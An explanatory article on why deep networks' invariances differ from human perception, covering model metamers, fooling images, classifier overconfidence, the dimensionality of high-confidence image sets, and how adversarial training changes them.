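# Why deep neural networks' invariances differ from human ones, and what adversarial training does to them

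## What invariances and metamers are

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sound recording, into an output through a long series of simple calculations. Training sets the numbers used in these calculations by adjusting them, example by example, until the outputs are mostly right. Such networks can identify the object in a picture or the word in a recording, and neuroscientists use them as models of human sight and hearing.

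To name things correctly, a network must respond in the same way to many different inputs. This sameness of response is called an invariance. Human perception has invariances too, but *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) found that they often differ from those of networks, even though people and networks perform much the same task. An image that looks like noise to people can produce almost exactly the same activity late in a network as a natural photograph does, and the same holds for noise-like sounds and spoken words. Adversarial training, which engineers devised to protect networks from small, deliberately misleading changes to their inputs, reduces the discrepancy but does not remove it.

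### From an input to a category

A network receives a colour image as a list of numbers, three for every pixel, and passes it through a sequence of stages. Each stage is a layer or block of layers, and experimenters can read out the numbers it computes, called its activations. In a convolutional network, the most common kind for images, most stages combine a few operations. Convolution slides a small filter across the image and records how strongly each patch matches it. Rectification replaces every negative result with zero. Max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) traces the design to the Neocognitron, which Fukushima built in 1980 based on Hubel and Wiesel's discoveries about the visual system.

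A well-known example is AlexNet, the eight-layer network that Krizhevsky and colleagues trained for an object-recognition contest in 2012. *Neural Encoding and Decoding with Deep Learning for Dynamic Natural Vision* (2016) describes its first five layers as convolutional and its last three as fully connected, meaning that each unit takes input from every output of the previous layer. The final layer computes a raw score for each category and applies the softmax function, which raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. The resulting numbers are positive and add up to one, and the network's answer is the category with the largest number. Networks for speech differ mainly in their first stage. CochCNN9, one of the networks in *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses*, begins with a hand-designed model of the cochlea,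 the inner-ear organ that separates sound into frequencies, followed by convolution, normalisation and pooling.

Some invariance is built into these operations. If four neighbouring values are 1, 7, 0 and 2, max-pooling gives 7, and it still gives 7 if the feature moves over by one place and the values become 0, 1, 7 and 2. The rest comes from training. Without invariance, recognition would be impossible. According to *Feedforward object-vision models only tolerate small image variations compared to human*, one object can cast an unlimited number of patterns on the retina, depending on its distance, position and lighting, the viewing angle and the background, so the chance of seeing exactly the same pattern twice is close to zero. People still recognise objects at a glance. DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust (2012), in *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?*, attribute this ability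 to a largely feedforward cascade in the brain, meaning that signals mostly travel from stage to stage without looping back. Recognising speech also requires invariance, since a word remains the same word in a high or low voice and with a rising or falling intonation.

Recognizing speech requires ignoring the differences between speakers while keeping the differences between words. Vowels differ chiefly in their formants, the frequency bands at which the vocal tract concentrates acoustic energy. According to *Why are listeners hindered by talker variability?*, the vowel of "heed" from one speaker can have the same first and second formants as the vowel of "hid" from another, yet listeners classify such vowels almost without error. A listener who retained only those two measurements could not tell the vowels apart. Nothing guarantees that a network and a person will ignore the same differences.

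### Metamers in colour vision

To find out what information an observer discards, vision scientists have long looked for metamers, which are physically different stimuli to which that observer responds identically. The classic examples are colours. Light of a single wavelength, 580 nanometres, looks yellow. Morimoto, Linhares and colleagues (2024) note in *How many surfaces can you distinguish by color?* that a mixture of 560 and 620 nanometres, in the right proportions, looks exactly the same, although it contains no light at 580 nanometres.

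The explanation lies in the cones, the receptors that serve daylight vision. There are three types, and Stockman and Rider (2023), in *Formulae for generating standard and individual human cone spectral sensitivities*, put the peak absorption of their pigments at about 552, 530 and 417 nanometres. A cone's output depends only on the rate at which it absorbs photons, which vision scientists call the principle of univariance. A dim light near the peak and a brighter one away from it can therefore produce the same output, so the output alone doesn't identify the wavelength. Each cone type in effect adds up the energy at all wavelengths, weighted by its own sensitivity. A spectrum can vary in indefinitely many ways, but the eye reduces it to three sums, so any two spectra with the same three sums will look alike.

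*Foveated metamers of the early visual system* (Broderick, Rufo and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Newton had already remarked that a mixture can reproduce the colour of a single wavelength, and that colour matches led to the hypothesis of three-dimensional colour vision more than a century before physiologists confirmed it. It traces the modern sense of the word "metamer" to a 1919 chapter by the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald. Metamers are attractive as a tool because researchers can learn something about an observer's visual system just by finding out which stimuli the observer confuses.

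A claim that two stimuli are metamers is incomplete unless it specifies the observer, whether a person or a neural network. In a computer simulation of about 203 million pairs of surfaces, Morimoto and colleagues counted about 12,700 pairs that people with three cone types could confuse. For people who lack the middle-wavelength cone, and so reduce the spectrum to two numbers instead of three, they counted about 180,000, roughly fourteen times as many. Stockman and Rider point out that matches vary a little even among people with normal colour vision, because the lens, the cone pigments and the macular pigment (a filter that light crosses before it reaches the cone pigments) differ from one person to another.

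### Why a lost difference stays lost

A toy network shows the same thing in miniature. Let the input be three numbers, x1, x2 and x3, and let the first stage compute two:

(x1 + x2, max(0, x3))

The inputs (3, 1, −2) and (−6, 10, −9) both give (4, 0), because the first two numbers in each add up to 4 and rectification turns the negative third number into 0. The two inputs differ in every position, but they are metamers for this stage, as are all inputs whose first two numbers add up to 4 and whose third is zero or negative.

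A second stage receives (4, 0) in both cases, so it must produce the same output for both, whatever it computes. In a feedforward network, no later stage can recover a difference that an earlier one has dropped, but it can drop more. If the second stage adds its two inputs, for example, then (1, 0, 3), which the first stage kept distinct by mapping it to (1, 3), also ends up at 4. With each stage, the set of inputs that the network treats alike can only grow or stay the same.

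The principle needs qualifying for networks with shortcuts that carry activations around a stage, because a difference missing at one point may survive along another path. Feather and colleagues dealt with this by matching activations only at points where all the paths rejoin. Brains also have feedback, but Broderick and colleagues argue that the principle still holds as long as the feedback brings no new information about the stimulus. A fresh look, which a network given one still image cannot take, does bring new information and can separate what a single glance confuses. In the simulation by Morimoto and colleagues, tilting the surfaces so that they caught light from another direction resolved 88.5% of the confusable pairs outdoors for people with three cone types.

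### Four sets of stimuli around one photograph

A deep network's counterpart of a colour match is a model metamer, a synthetic stimulus that produces activations matching those of a natural stimulus at a chosen stage of the network. It is usually made by gradually altering noise with an optimisation procedure. To explain what metamers can reveal, Feather and colleagues consider four sets of images around a reference image, such as a photograph of a bear.

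| | For people | For the model |
|---|---|---|
| Same category | All images that people would also call a bear | All images that the model also labels "bear" |
| Same response | All images that people cannot tell from the photograph | All images whose activations at the chosen stage match the photograph's |

In each column, the lower set lies inside the upper one, because people put images they cannot tell apart in the same category, and a feedforward classifier gives the same label to images with matching activations. The interesting questions are about how the human and network sets overlap.

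If a model had the invariances of human object recognition, people would call every metamer of a bear photograph a bear, whichever stage of the model it came from. They might still be able to tell the metamers from the photograph, because a network trained only to name objects may discard the pattern of the fur, which people can see and may use for other purposes. Feather and colleagues therefore ask people what an image shows, not whether it looks identical to the original. Passing this test proves little by itself, since a model that simply copied its input would pass. A failure is more informative, because it rules the model out as an account of how people recognise objects.

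A model's invariances can differ from people's in two ways. In an adversarial example, someone changes a photograph of a bear so slightly that people see no relevant difference, but the model changes its answer. An unrecognisable metamer produces the same activations as the original photograph, so the model still classifies it as a bear, but people see something else or nothing in particular. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) describes deep networks as too sensitive to changes that are irrelevant to the task and too invariant to changes that matter to it. The paper uses "excessive invariance" to mean a model's failure to respond to a change that alters the category for people.

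### How large a change is, and why one cure need not bring the other

Researchers usually measure how much an input was altered by comparing it with the original number by number and combining the differences into a single number, called a norm. The L∞ norm is the size of the largest change to any single number. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Between the toy inputs (3, 1, −2) and (−6, 10, −9), the changes are −9, 9 and −7, so the L∞ norm is 9 and the L2 norm is the square root of 211, about 14.5.

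The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change that an attack or a training procedure may make, measured by a stated norm. Feather and colleagues tested the robustness of their vision models with an L∞ budget of 4/255 and an L2 budget of 3. Colour values are usually scaled from 0 to 1, and an ordinary image file stores them in 256 levels, so the L∞ budget lets every value in the image move by up to four levels. The L2 budget limits the total change across the image. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, and an attacker could use up an L2 budget of 3 by shifting all of them by about two levels each, or by moving nine of them from one end of the scale to the other.

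Norms are only a rough measure of what people notice. Two samples of white noise differ at nearly every pixel and are far apart by any norm, but Broderick and colleagues observe that people typically cannot distinguish them. People overlook or disregard changes within a small budget, but they also overlook some larger changes.

Adversarial training alters the training inputs, within a set limit, to mislead the network, and trains it to give the correct label anyway. A standard-trained network is trained without these alterations. Adversarial robustness is how well a network keeps its accuracy under attacks that stay within a stated limit.

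A network that resists adversarial examples need not have human-like invariances in general, as the toy network shows. Suppose it answers "bear" whenever x1 + x2 is greater than zero, while people look only at x1 and see a bear whenever it is positive. At the input (3, 1, −2), the sum is 4. An attacker with an L∞ budget of 1 can lower x1 and x2 by at most 1 each, which reduces the sum to 2, so the network still answers "bear". People still see a bear too, since x1 is at least 2. The network is therefore robust at this input within this budget. But (−6, 10, −9) produces exactly the same activations, and people see no bear there because x1 is negative. The robustness guarantee covers only changes of at most 1, and the two inputs are 9 apart in L∞ distance.

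Feather and colleagues use their four sets to make the general point that robustness requires the images people cannot tell apart from the reference to lie within the model's category, but does not require the model's metamers to lie within the human category. A network that answered "bear" to every image would meet the first requirement, even though every image would be a metamer of every other at its final stage. Recognisable metamers don't guarantee robustness either. A stage that copied its input exactly would have no unrecognisable metamers, but a classifier reading from that stage could still be arbitrarily fragile.

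Adversarial training might still help with both problems, though Feather and colleagues write that it was not clear in advance what to expect. It might even do harm, since a network trained not to respond to small changes may stop responding to some that matter. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports classifiers in which robustness within a norm bound went along with greater vulnerability to changes that alter the true category but not the model's answer.

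## How networks come to label meaningless images with confidence

Years before the first model metamers, researchers knew about fooling images, which contain no recognisable object but which a network assigns to a category with high confidence. A fooling image only has to be placed in the category, whereas a metamer has to reproduce the activations that a particular photograph produces in the network. Speech networks have the same weakness and label some unintelligible sounds as words.

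### Breeding images for a network

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, had hoped to evolve recognisable pictures, with trained networks scoring them. They used AlexNet, which had learned 1,000 categories from 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, and LeNet, a smaller network that had learned to read handwritten digits from 60,000 MNIST examples.

The pictures came from an evolutionary algorithm, a search procedure modelled on natural selection. For each category, it keeps the image that the network has scored highest so far. At each step it randomly alters one of these images and runs the result through the network. The altered image replaces the current one in every category where it scores higher. No person looks at the pictures during the search.

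Nguyen and colleagues altered the images in two ways. With a direct encoding, every pixel can change independently, and the results look like the static on an untuned television. With an indirect encoding, a small formula computes each pixel's colour from its position, and the algorithm alters the formula. One alteration affects many pixels at once and tends to produce symmetry and repetition. This encoding can also produce recognisable pictures. Users of the website Picbreeder had bred images with it by selecting the ones theyliked, and AlexNet often labelled those images much as the users did.

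The pictures selected using a network's scores were unrecognisable. LeNet labelled both static and patterned images as digits with 99.99% confidence, and the static reached that level in fewer than 50 generations. AlexNet was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence was only about 22%, although 45 categories had an image at 99% or more. With patterned images, the median reached 88% after 5,000 generations, similar to the figure for natural photographs. A third method, gradient ascent, also reached 99.99%. It calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect a category's score, changes all the pixels in the direction that raises the score, and repeats.

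The patterned images shared some features with the categories AlexNet assigned them. The one it labelled "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. To get a high score, an image needs only the features that set a category apart from the other 999. Many images repeated one feature, and when the researchers deleted some of the copies, the network's confidence often dropped a little. They concluded that the network relied more on small and middle-sized features than on the overall structure of objects, because otherwise extra pairs of ears should make a picture look less like a fox.

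Some of these features lead more than one network to the same label. When Nguyen and colleagues trained two ImageNet networks that differed only in their random starting values, the networks gave the same label to about 64% of the images evolved using either one. For AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which differ in design, the figure was about 20%.

The researchers retrained the networks with fooling images in a category of their own, then evolved new images against the retrained networks. This did not help with digits. After 15 rounds, when fooling images made up a quarter of the training set, evolution still found new ones that the network labelled with 99.99% confidence. For ImageNet, adding 9,000 fooling images lowered the median confidence for the next batch from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable Picbreeder images into the fooling category. It had learned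 to detect the image generator's style, which is easier than learning what makes a picture meaningless.

### What a confidence score measures

A confidence of 99.99% sounds like a statement about how well an image fits a category. It is really a statement about how far one category's score is ahead of the others. With two categories, the softmax function gives the leading one a probability of

1 / (1 + e^(−gap)),

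where the gap is the difference between the raw scores. A gap of 2 gives 0.88 and a gap of 10 gives 0.99995. The level of the scores drops out: 12 against 2 yields exactly the same confidence as −90 against −100. With 1,000 categories, a leader that is 10 ahead of every rival still gets about 0.96. Because the probabilities must add up to one, a network without a category for "none of these" can express doubt only by giving several categories similar scores, and ordinary training on labelled photographs never asks it to do so for a meaningless image.

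Training only requires the boundaries between categories to separate the training images correctly, but those boundaries extend through the whole space of possible images, most of which are unrecognisable. For example, a classifier might tell apples from melons by weight, with its boundary at half a kilogram and a score gap that grows with distance from that boundary. It would label a lorry a melon with more confidence than it has for any real melon, because the lorry's weight is much further from the boundary. Nguyen and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind. A discriminative model, which learns only the probability of a label given an image, may assign a category a region far larger than the one its examples occupy. An image deep inside that region can get high confidence without being near any of the examples.

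A generative model also estimates how probable the image is, so it could in principle lower its confidence in a label when the image is improbable. Nguyen and colleagues could not test this at ImageNet scale. However, *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) cites findings that generative models can also assign high probability to inputs unlike those they model.

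Hein and colleagues proved that something like the lorry problem affects ReLU networks, a very broad class that uses rectification and may also include convolution, pooling and shortcuts around stages. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region every category's score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Because the number of regions is finite, a straight line outward from the origin eventually enters one that it never leaves. There, each score changes at a constant rate along the line, and unless two categories have identical rates, the gap between their scores grows without limit.

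Suppose that in this last region one category's score is 0.3t + 1 and the other's is 0.1t + 4, where t is the distance travelled. The first score exceeds the second by 0.2t − 3. At t = 25 this gap is 2 and the first category has a probability of 0.88; at t = 65 the gap is 10 and the probability is 0.99995. By the theorem, for almost every direction and any level of confidence short of certainty, the network exceeds that level for some category if the input lies far enough out. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common way to reduce overconfidence, only increases the distance needed to reach that level.

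The theorem does not directly explain fooling images, however. It needs inputs that can grow without bound, whereas pixel values run from 0 to 1, and confidence need not already be high at the edge of that range. The theorem does establish that rectification and linear scores contain no mechanism that lowers confidence away from the data. Other classifiers, such as radial basis function networks, have one. Each score in such a network is a sum of terms that fade with the distance to a training example, so the scores approach zero far from all the examples, and every category gets nearly the same probability.

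Training can partly correct networks' overconfidence about meaningless images. Hein and colleagues added noise images to the training set and trained the network to give every category equal confidence on them. The network remained confident about images close to that noise, so they searched around each noise image for the neighbour that the network classified most confidently and trained on that neighbour instead. This lowered confidence on noise and on photographs from unrelated collections, with a similar error rate on the original task.

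### How far a category extends through image space

For images, this has to be measured, and Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli did so in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (March 2026). For each category, they consider the set of all images, with pixel values between 0 and 1, that a network assigns to the category with a probability above 0.9. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold, though "high-confidence set" is a plainer name.

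Nobody can list every image that a network assigns to a category with high confidence, so the researchers draw samples. Each sample starts as an image of random noise in which every pixel value is equally likely. Gradient ascent then raises the probability of the chosen category, and any pixel value that leaves the permitted range is reset to the nearest limit. The search stops once the probability passes 0.9. The researchers collected up to a million samples this way and asked how many directions they vary in.

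Their main measure is the participation ratio. It starts from the variances λ1, λ2, …, λD of the samples along D perpendicular directions, chosen so that the samples vary independently (strictly, without correlation) along them:

d = (λ1 + λ2 + … + λD)² / (λ1² + λ2² + … + λD²)

If the variances along three directions are 4, 4 and 0, the ratio is 64/32 = 2, as it should be for a flat disc. If they are 8, 0.1 and 0.1, it is about 1.05, because the samples lie nearly on a line. The ratio reaches D when all the variances are equal.

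A small colour image from the CIFAR-10 collection consists of 3,072 numbers. For a standard-trained network that classified about 95% of the test images correctly, the participation ratio of a high-confidence set was about 3,060, compared with about 10 for the natural photographs in a category. On ImageNet, where an image consists of 150,528 numbers and the researchers lowered the confidence threshold to 0.8, the ratio for a standard-trained network was over 130,000, compared with about 20 for photographs. The ImageNet figure is a lower bound because the estimate was still rising at a million samples. A second method, which uses the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours and is known to underestimate high dimensions, gave at least 500 for CIFAR-10, compared with about 20 for photographs.

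CLIP learns to match images with captions and has no fixed list of categories, so Salvatore and colleagues could compare meaningful captions with a meaningless string. They searched for images that matched a caption such as "a photo of a bedroom" and for images that matched "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg". Both sets had a participation ratio above 135,000, with no statistically detectable difference, and the samples from both looked like noise. The dimension therefore seems to depend little on what a caption means. However, the search used a strict threshold, requiring a similarity score of 0.6 out of a maximum of 1. Photographs typically score about 0.3 with a vague caption, and white noise about 0.25, so typical photographs of cats would not belong to the "cat" set.

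### From dimension to adversarial examples

Salvatore and colleagues propose that adversarial examples exist because these sets are so large. If the "cat" set extends in nearly every direction of image space, then some part of it is close to any photograph of a dog, and a small change will move the photograph into the set.

They work this out for a toy case in which the set is a filled ellipsoid with d dimensions, placed at random in a space of D dimensions. Take a random point and the random centre of the ellipsoid, both inside a cube with sides of length 1. Along each axis, their squared difference is 1/6 on average. In the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no thickness, none of this difference can be made up, so those directions contribute (D − d)/6 to the squared distance. In the other d directions, the point is typically √(d/6) away from the centre, and the ellipsoid covers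 part or all of that with its own radius. Writing R for its effective radius, the expected squared distance is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

With D = 3,072 and d = 20, the first term alone is about 509, almost as large as the average squared distance of 512 between two random points. In the researchers' simulation, the squared distance falls to about 50 once the ellipsoid has the full number of dimensions. That is a large drop, but 50 is still too far for an adversarial example. Under the usual L∞ budget for CIFAR-10, an attack may change every value by up to 8/255, which covers a squared distance of at most about 3. The toy case supports the direction of the argument, but the size of the effect has to be measured in experiments.

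The experiment used 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard for adversarial robustness. Their accuracy under attacks within the budget of 8/255 ranged from 0% to over 70%. More robust networks had high-confidence sets of lower dimension, with a participation ratio of about 250 for the most robust. The squared distance from random noise to these sets rose with robustness, from nearly zero to about 600. ImageNet networks showed the same trends.

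Some samples also became recognisable, but only at high robustness. In a network with 43% accuracy under attack, no sample was recognisable, and the participation ratios ran from about 1,400 to 3,000. In a network with 71% accuracy under attack, Salvatore and colleagues could recognise a horse, a dog and a deer in samples from sets with participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80. They judged this by eye, without a panel of observers. Even in the most robust networks, the main directions of variation in the sets matched those of natural photographs barely better than chance.

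### What a search from noise can establish

The search procedure affects these figures. Uniform noise varies equally in all directions, so its participation ratio is the full 3,072. If the search has to change a noise image only slightly before the network becomes confident, the finished samples are still almost the noise they started as, and their participation ratio must be close to 3,072, whatever the rest of the set is like. The 3,060 for a standard-trained network therefore mainly reflects the fact that the set passes very near almost every noise image. That matters, but it is largely the same finding as the short distance. The two tests on the 18 networks are not independent, because when the search has to move further, the samples also have more opportunity to lose the variety of the noise. As a check, starting from photographs instead of noise gave slightly shorter distances for the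 "truck" category, and these rose and fell with the original distances.

Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) independently found a high dimension in *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, using a different method. They searched within a random flat slice through image space and added dimensions to the slice until it reliably contained an image that the network assigned to the chosen category. In three-dimensional space, two planes generally meet but two lines generally don't. Similarly, the fewer dimensions the slice needs to meet the set of images assigned to a category, the more dimensions that set has. On CIFAR-10, with a threshold of 50%, the estimated dimension was above 3,000 for every category of a standard-trained network.

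In their comparisons, networks with higher-dimensional sets were more accurate and more resistant to random noise and other common kinds of image damage. Networks that had memorised randomly shuffled labels, and so had learned nothing useful about new images, had lower-dimensional sets. Salvatore and colleagues tested resistance to deliberate attacks, which is a different property, so their results and these can both be right. But low dimension alone cannot be a sign of human-like perception, because a network that has only memorised random labels can have it too.

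The search method also determines which images in a set are found. In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) searched for images that match a caption according to CLIP. Adjusting pixels directly gave noise-like patterns. They then built each image as a sum of layers, from a single patch of colour up to full resolution, and adjusted all the layers together. During the search, they also randomly shifted the image and added noise. This produced recognisable volcanoes and street scenes without any model trained to generate images. CLIP's matches for a caption therefore include recognisable pictures as well as noise. A search that starts from noise and stops at the first success will rarely find the recognisable ones, and its samples don't show what proportion of the set is recognisable.

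Photographs are also only some of the images people recognise: they can identify a cat in a drawing, in a photograph with odd colours, or under faint noise, which can point in any of the 3,072 directions. The human counterpart of a high-confidence set is therefore larger than a collection of photographs, and we can't sample it by gradient ascent because we can't compute a gradient for human judgements. The comparison across networks is also imperfect, because robust networks typically give even correctly classified photographs only 60–70% confidence. Using the same 0.9 threshold for all networks therefore picks out a more extreme set for robust networks than for standard-trained ones, which may explain some of the decline in dimension.

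Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks confidently accept exponentially more images than people do, since volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. This conclusion depends heavily on that relationship, which doesn't always hold. In a CIFAR-10 network, the set of images confidently assigned to each of the ten categories has about 3,060 dimensions. These sets can't all fill most of the space, because they don't overlap: no image can have a probability above 0.9 for two categories. They must lie side by side, like thin layers. The measurements leave little doubt that almost any meaningless image is close to one that a standard-trained network labels with confidence, but they don't give the ratio of the network set's volume to the human set's.

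### Whether people can guess the network's answer

All of this assumes that fooling images mean nothing to people, which Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*. They told online participants about a machine that looks at pictures and names them, sometimes with surprising results, and asked them to guess its answers. They mainly used 48 of the patterned images that Nguyen and colleagues had evolved using AlexNet.

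When participants chose between the network's label and one picked at random from the other 47, they chose the network's label 74% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They also favoured the network's label more often than chance when the alternative was its second choice, such as "pretzel" instead of "bagel" for a round golden blob. In a harder version they chose among all 48 labels, and a separate group saw the same images and labels but was simply asked "What is this?". In another test, participants saw eight images of coloured static at once and picked the one that best matched a given label. Zhou and Firestone mainly reported the share of participants who agreed with the network more often than chance, which was at least 81% in each of these experiments.

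In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) objected that this measure barely reflects how strong the agreement is. With 48 labels and 48 images, a participant who matched the network twice counted as agreeing with it, just as one who matched it every time did, and so did half of those who matched it only once. About 45% of participants choosing at random would therefore count as agreeing with the network. Dujmović and colleagues recalculated the results as the average share of images on which a participant's choice matched the network's.

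| Task | Participants counted as agreeing | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's label or a random one | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Network's first or second choice | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| All 48 labels, guessing the machine's answer | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| All 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 10% | 2% |
| Eight images of static | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |

None of the 335 participants in the two 48-label experiments agreed with the network on half the images or more. Agreement also varied from image to image. A few images, such as one of a chain-link fence, showed the labeled object, but agreement was at or below chance for 21 of the 48.

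Dujmović and colleagues suspected that participants were using colours and simple shapes to rule out labels. For ten of the images, they chose the alternatives by hand so that all the options would share such features. One image, a glowing orange curve that the network labelled "volcano", came with the options lighter, missile, table lamp and volcano. Participants agreed with the network 49.8% of the time when the alternatives were random and 28.5% when they were well matched, compared with 25% expected by chance. The network had chosen from all 1,000 labels with more than 99% confidence for each of the ten images.

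Other changes removed the agreement. When the researchers replaced the pictures with the least convincing fooling images for the same ten categories, agreement fell below chance, though the network was just as confident about them. They also made new static images to fool AlexNet and another network, ResNet-18, and asked participants which of three images best matched a category. Participants agreed with the networks at chance overall, and no single image did significantly better. For images that ten different networks labelled with high confidence, two networks picked at random agreed on the label more than 90% of the time, but a network and a person choosing from well-matched labels agreed only about 10% of the time.

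The two papers disagree less about the data than about what counts as agreement between people and networks. Zhou and Firestone have good evidence that many fooling images contain features that people also associate with the label, as Nguyen and colleagues had noticed in the starfish and the baseball. They don't claim that participants spontaneously recognised the objects. A cloud can resemble a dog without appearing to be one, they point out, and a network forced to pick from a list can't make that distinction. But the forced choice doesn't explain a difference found in the experiments with well-matched labels. People also had to pick from a list, and they still found a glowing orange curve compatible with several objects, while the network gave nearly all its probability to one.

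## The metamer test and what people recognised

A fooling image shows only a network's final answer. AlexNet labels a glowing orange curve "volcano", but that doesn't show whether the curve and a real volcano produce similar activations halfway through the network or only get the same label at the end. Model metamers can help because experimenters can make them for any stage and ask people what they show. If people recognise metamers from the third stage but not from the sixth, somewhere between those stages the network has discarded information that people need.

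Feather, Durango and colleagues introduced the test in *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems* (2019), using three vision networks trained on ImageNet and five auditory networks. Sixteen people sorted the image metamers into 16 categories, and sixteen people listened to the speech metamers and chose the word they heard from 587 options. People could recognise most metamers from early layers, but not those from the final stages of any of the three vision networks or of a network trained to recognise words.

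The machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2019) published its reviews with the paper. One reviewer thought the results for the early and final layers were already known, because early layers lose little information, so their metamers have to resemble the original, and earlier work had shown that noise can produce any set of final scores. The reviewer agreed that it was worth finding out where between those layers recognition fails.

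In 2023, Feather and colleagues tested ten vision networks with ordinary training, along with others whose training or architecture might have made their invariances more human-like. They used a stricter check that each synthetic stimulus was a metamer. They also compared the results with two common measures of such networks, resistance to adversarial attacks and the ability to predict brain responses.

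### Making a metamer

The 2023 procedure starts by running a natural image or sound through a network and recording every activation at the chosen stage. Call this list of numbers A. The computer then generates noise, which favours no particular category. For images, it draws each colour value at random from a narrow bell curve around mid-grey (mean 0.5, standard deviation 0.05), which gives faint static. For sounds, the noise is almost silent. The noise produces its own activations, A′, at the same stage, and the mismatch between the two lists is

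‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖

where the double bars stand for the L2 norm. A perfect match scores 0, and an input that produced no activity at all would score 1.

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers used in its calculations, but metamer synthesis keeps them fixed and adjusts the input instead. It uses gradient descent to reduce the mismatch, much as some fooling images are made with gradient ascent, which raises a quantity instead of lowering it. The search takes 24,000 steps. At first, each step can move the image by an L2 distance of at most 1. This limit halves after every 3,000 steps, so it is 1/128 for the last 3,000.

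These limits would still let the search get from the noise to the original photograph. All the steps together could cover a distance of nearly 6,000, and no two images of 224 by 224 pixels are more than 388 apart. The search usually ends at a different image because only the activations guide it.

In the toy network from earlier, the first stage computes (x1 + x2, max(0, x3)), so the reference input (3, 1, −2) gives A = (4, 0). Suppose the search starts from the noise (0.5, −0.5, 0.2), which gives A′ = (0, 0.2) and a mismatch of about 1. Raising x1 and raising x2 reduce the mismatch equally, so gradient descent adds the same amount to both, and it lowers x3. It ends near (2.5, 1.5, 0), which gives (4, 0), matching A. But x1 still exceeds x2 by 1, as in the noise, whereas in the reference it exceeds x2 by 2. The stage discards this difference, so gradient descent doesn't correct it. Real networks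 aren't this simple, but the example suggests that a metamer can look like noise because the search does little to change the aspects of the noise that a stage is insensitive to.

Rectification can stall the search. Suppose the reference is (1, 0, 3), which gives (1, 3), and the noise has x3 = −0.2. The second activation should be 3 but is 0, and it stays 0 if x3 rises slightly to −0.1. The calculated slope is therefore zero, which gives the search no signal to raise x3. Feather and colleagues solved this by treating the slope of the rectification as 1 everywhere, but only at the stage they were matching. They had found in 2019 that this considerably improved the match at some layers. It changes only the direction of the search. The network still computes its activations as usual, so a good final match is genuine.

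A NeurIPS reviewer asked why the metamers did not have to match the activations before rectification. That would have been a stricter requirement, because a metamer would also have to reproduce the negative values that rectification sets to zero before the next stage. The resulting metamers would not have reflected any invariance that rectification itself creates.

### Why the search has no preference for natural images

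The method builds on work by Mahendran and Vedaldi, who reconstructed images from a network's activations in 2015. They added terms to the search that favour smooth images with moderate pixel values. This preference is called a natural-image prior, and it makes the results look more like photographs.

Feather and colleagues deliberately left the prior out of their test. In the toy network, a term favouring inputs with x1 − x2 = 2 would bring the search closer to the reference, although the stage itself retains no information about that difference. People might then recognise the result because of the prior, and the experiment would no longer measure the network's own invariances. It also isn't obvious what the prior should be for sounds. The researchers measured the effect of a smoothness prior separately, and it improved recognition, but the metamers were still less recognisable than photographs.

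### Which stimuli count as metamers

Gradient descent brings A′ close to A but never makes them identical, so Feather and colleagues needed a rule for deciding which matches were good enough. They used three measures. The Spearman correlation compares the rank order of the activations, and the Pearson correlation measures how closely one list follows a straight-line function of the other. Both ignore overall size. If a metamer doubled every activation, both correlations would be a perfect 1. The third measure, the signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, takes size into account:

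SNR = 10 log₁₀ [ Σx² / Σ(x − y)² ]

Here x stands for the activations produced by the natural stimulus and y for those produced by the metamer. If every activation in y is twice its value in x, the result is 0 decibels, which is a poor match. A mismatch of 0.1 by the earlier formula gives 20 decibels, and a mismatch of 0.01 gives 40.

To find the values expected by chance, the researchers calculated the same measures for a million random pairs of natural images or sounds from the training data. A metamer had to fall outside this null distribution on all three measures. ImageNet has 1,000 categories, so roughly a thousand of the million pairs would show the same kind of object, which means the comparison isn't only with unrelated pictures. A fixed cut-off would have been less suitable because the correlation between two unrelated stimuli varies across networks and stages.

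The network also had to give the metamer the same label as the original. Few stimuli passed the first check and failed this one. Feather and colleagues excluded any stimulus that failed either check.

### What participants did

People only had to name what they saw or heard, so this test is easier for a network to pass than the traditional metamer test, which requires that people can't tell the metamer from the original. Someone who can't recognise a metamer as a bear can tell it from the original photograph of the bear, so a network that fails this test would also fail the traditional one.

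A NeurIPS reviewer thought the metamer test was too demanding, because human vision supports many activities and a network trained for just one of them shouldn't be expected to have metamers that people recognise. This is a plausible reason why networks fail the test, but it doesn't make them better models of recognition. If people name objects using information that they also need for other purposes, a network that discards this information doesn't name objects the way people do.

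Feather and colleagues suggest that the brain might represent the identities of the word and the speaker in separate directions within the same pattern of activity. It could then recognise the word from any speaker without discarding information about the speaker's voice. Training on several tasks at once might encourage this arrangement.

The experiments on standard-trained networks were set up as follows.

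| | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 400 photographs, 25 from each of 16 categories | 400 two-second clips, each with a different word in the middle |
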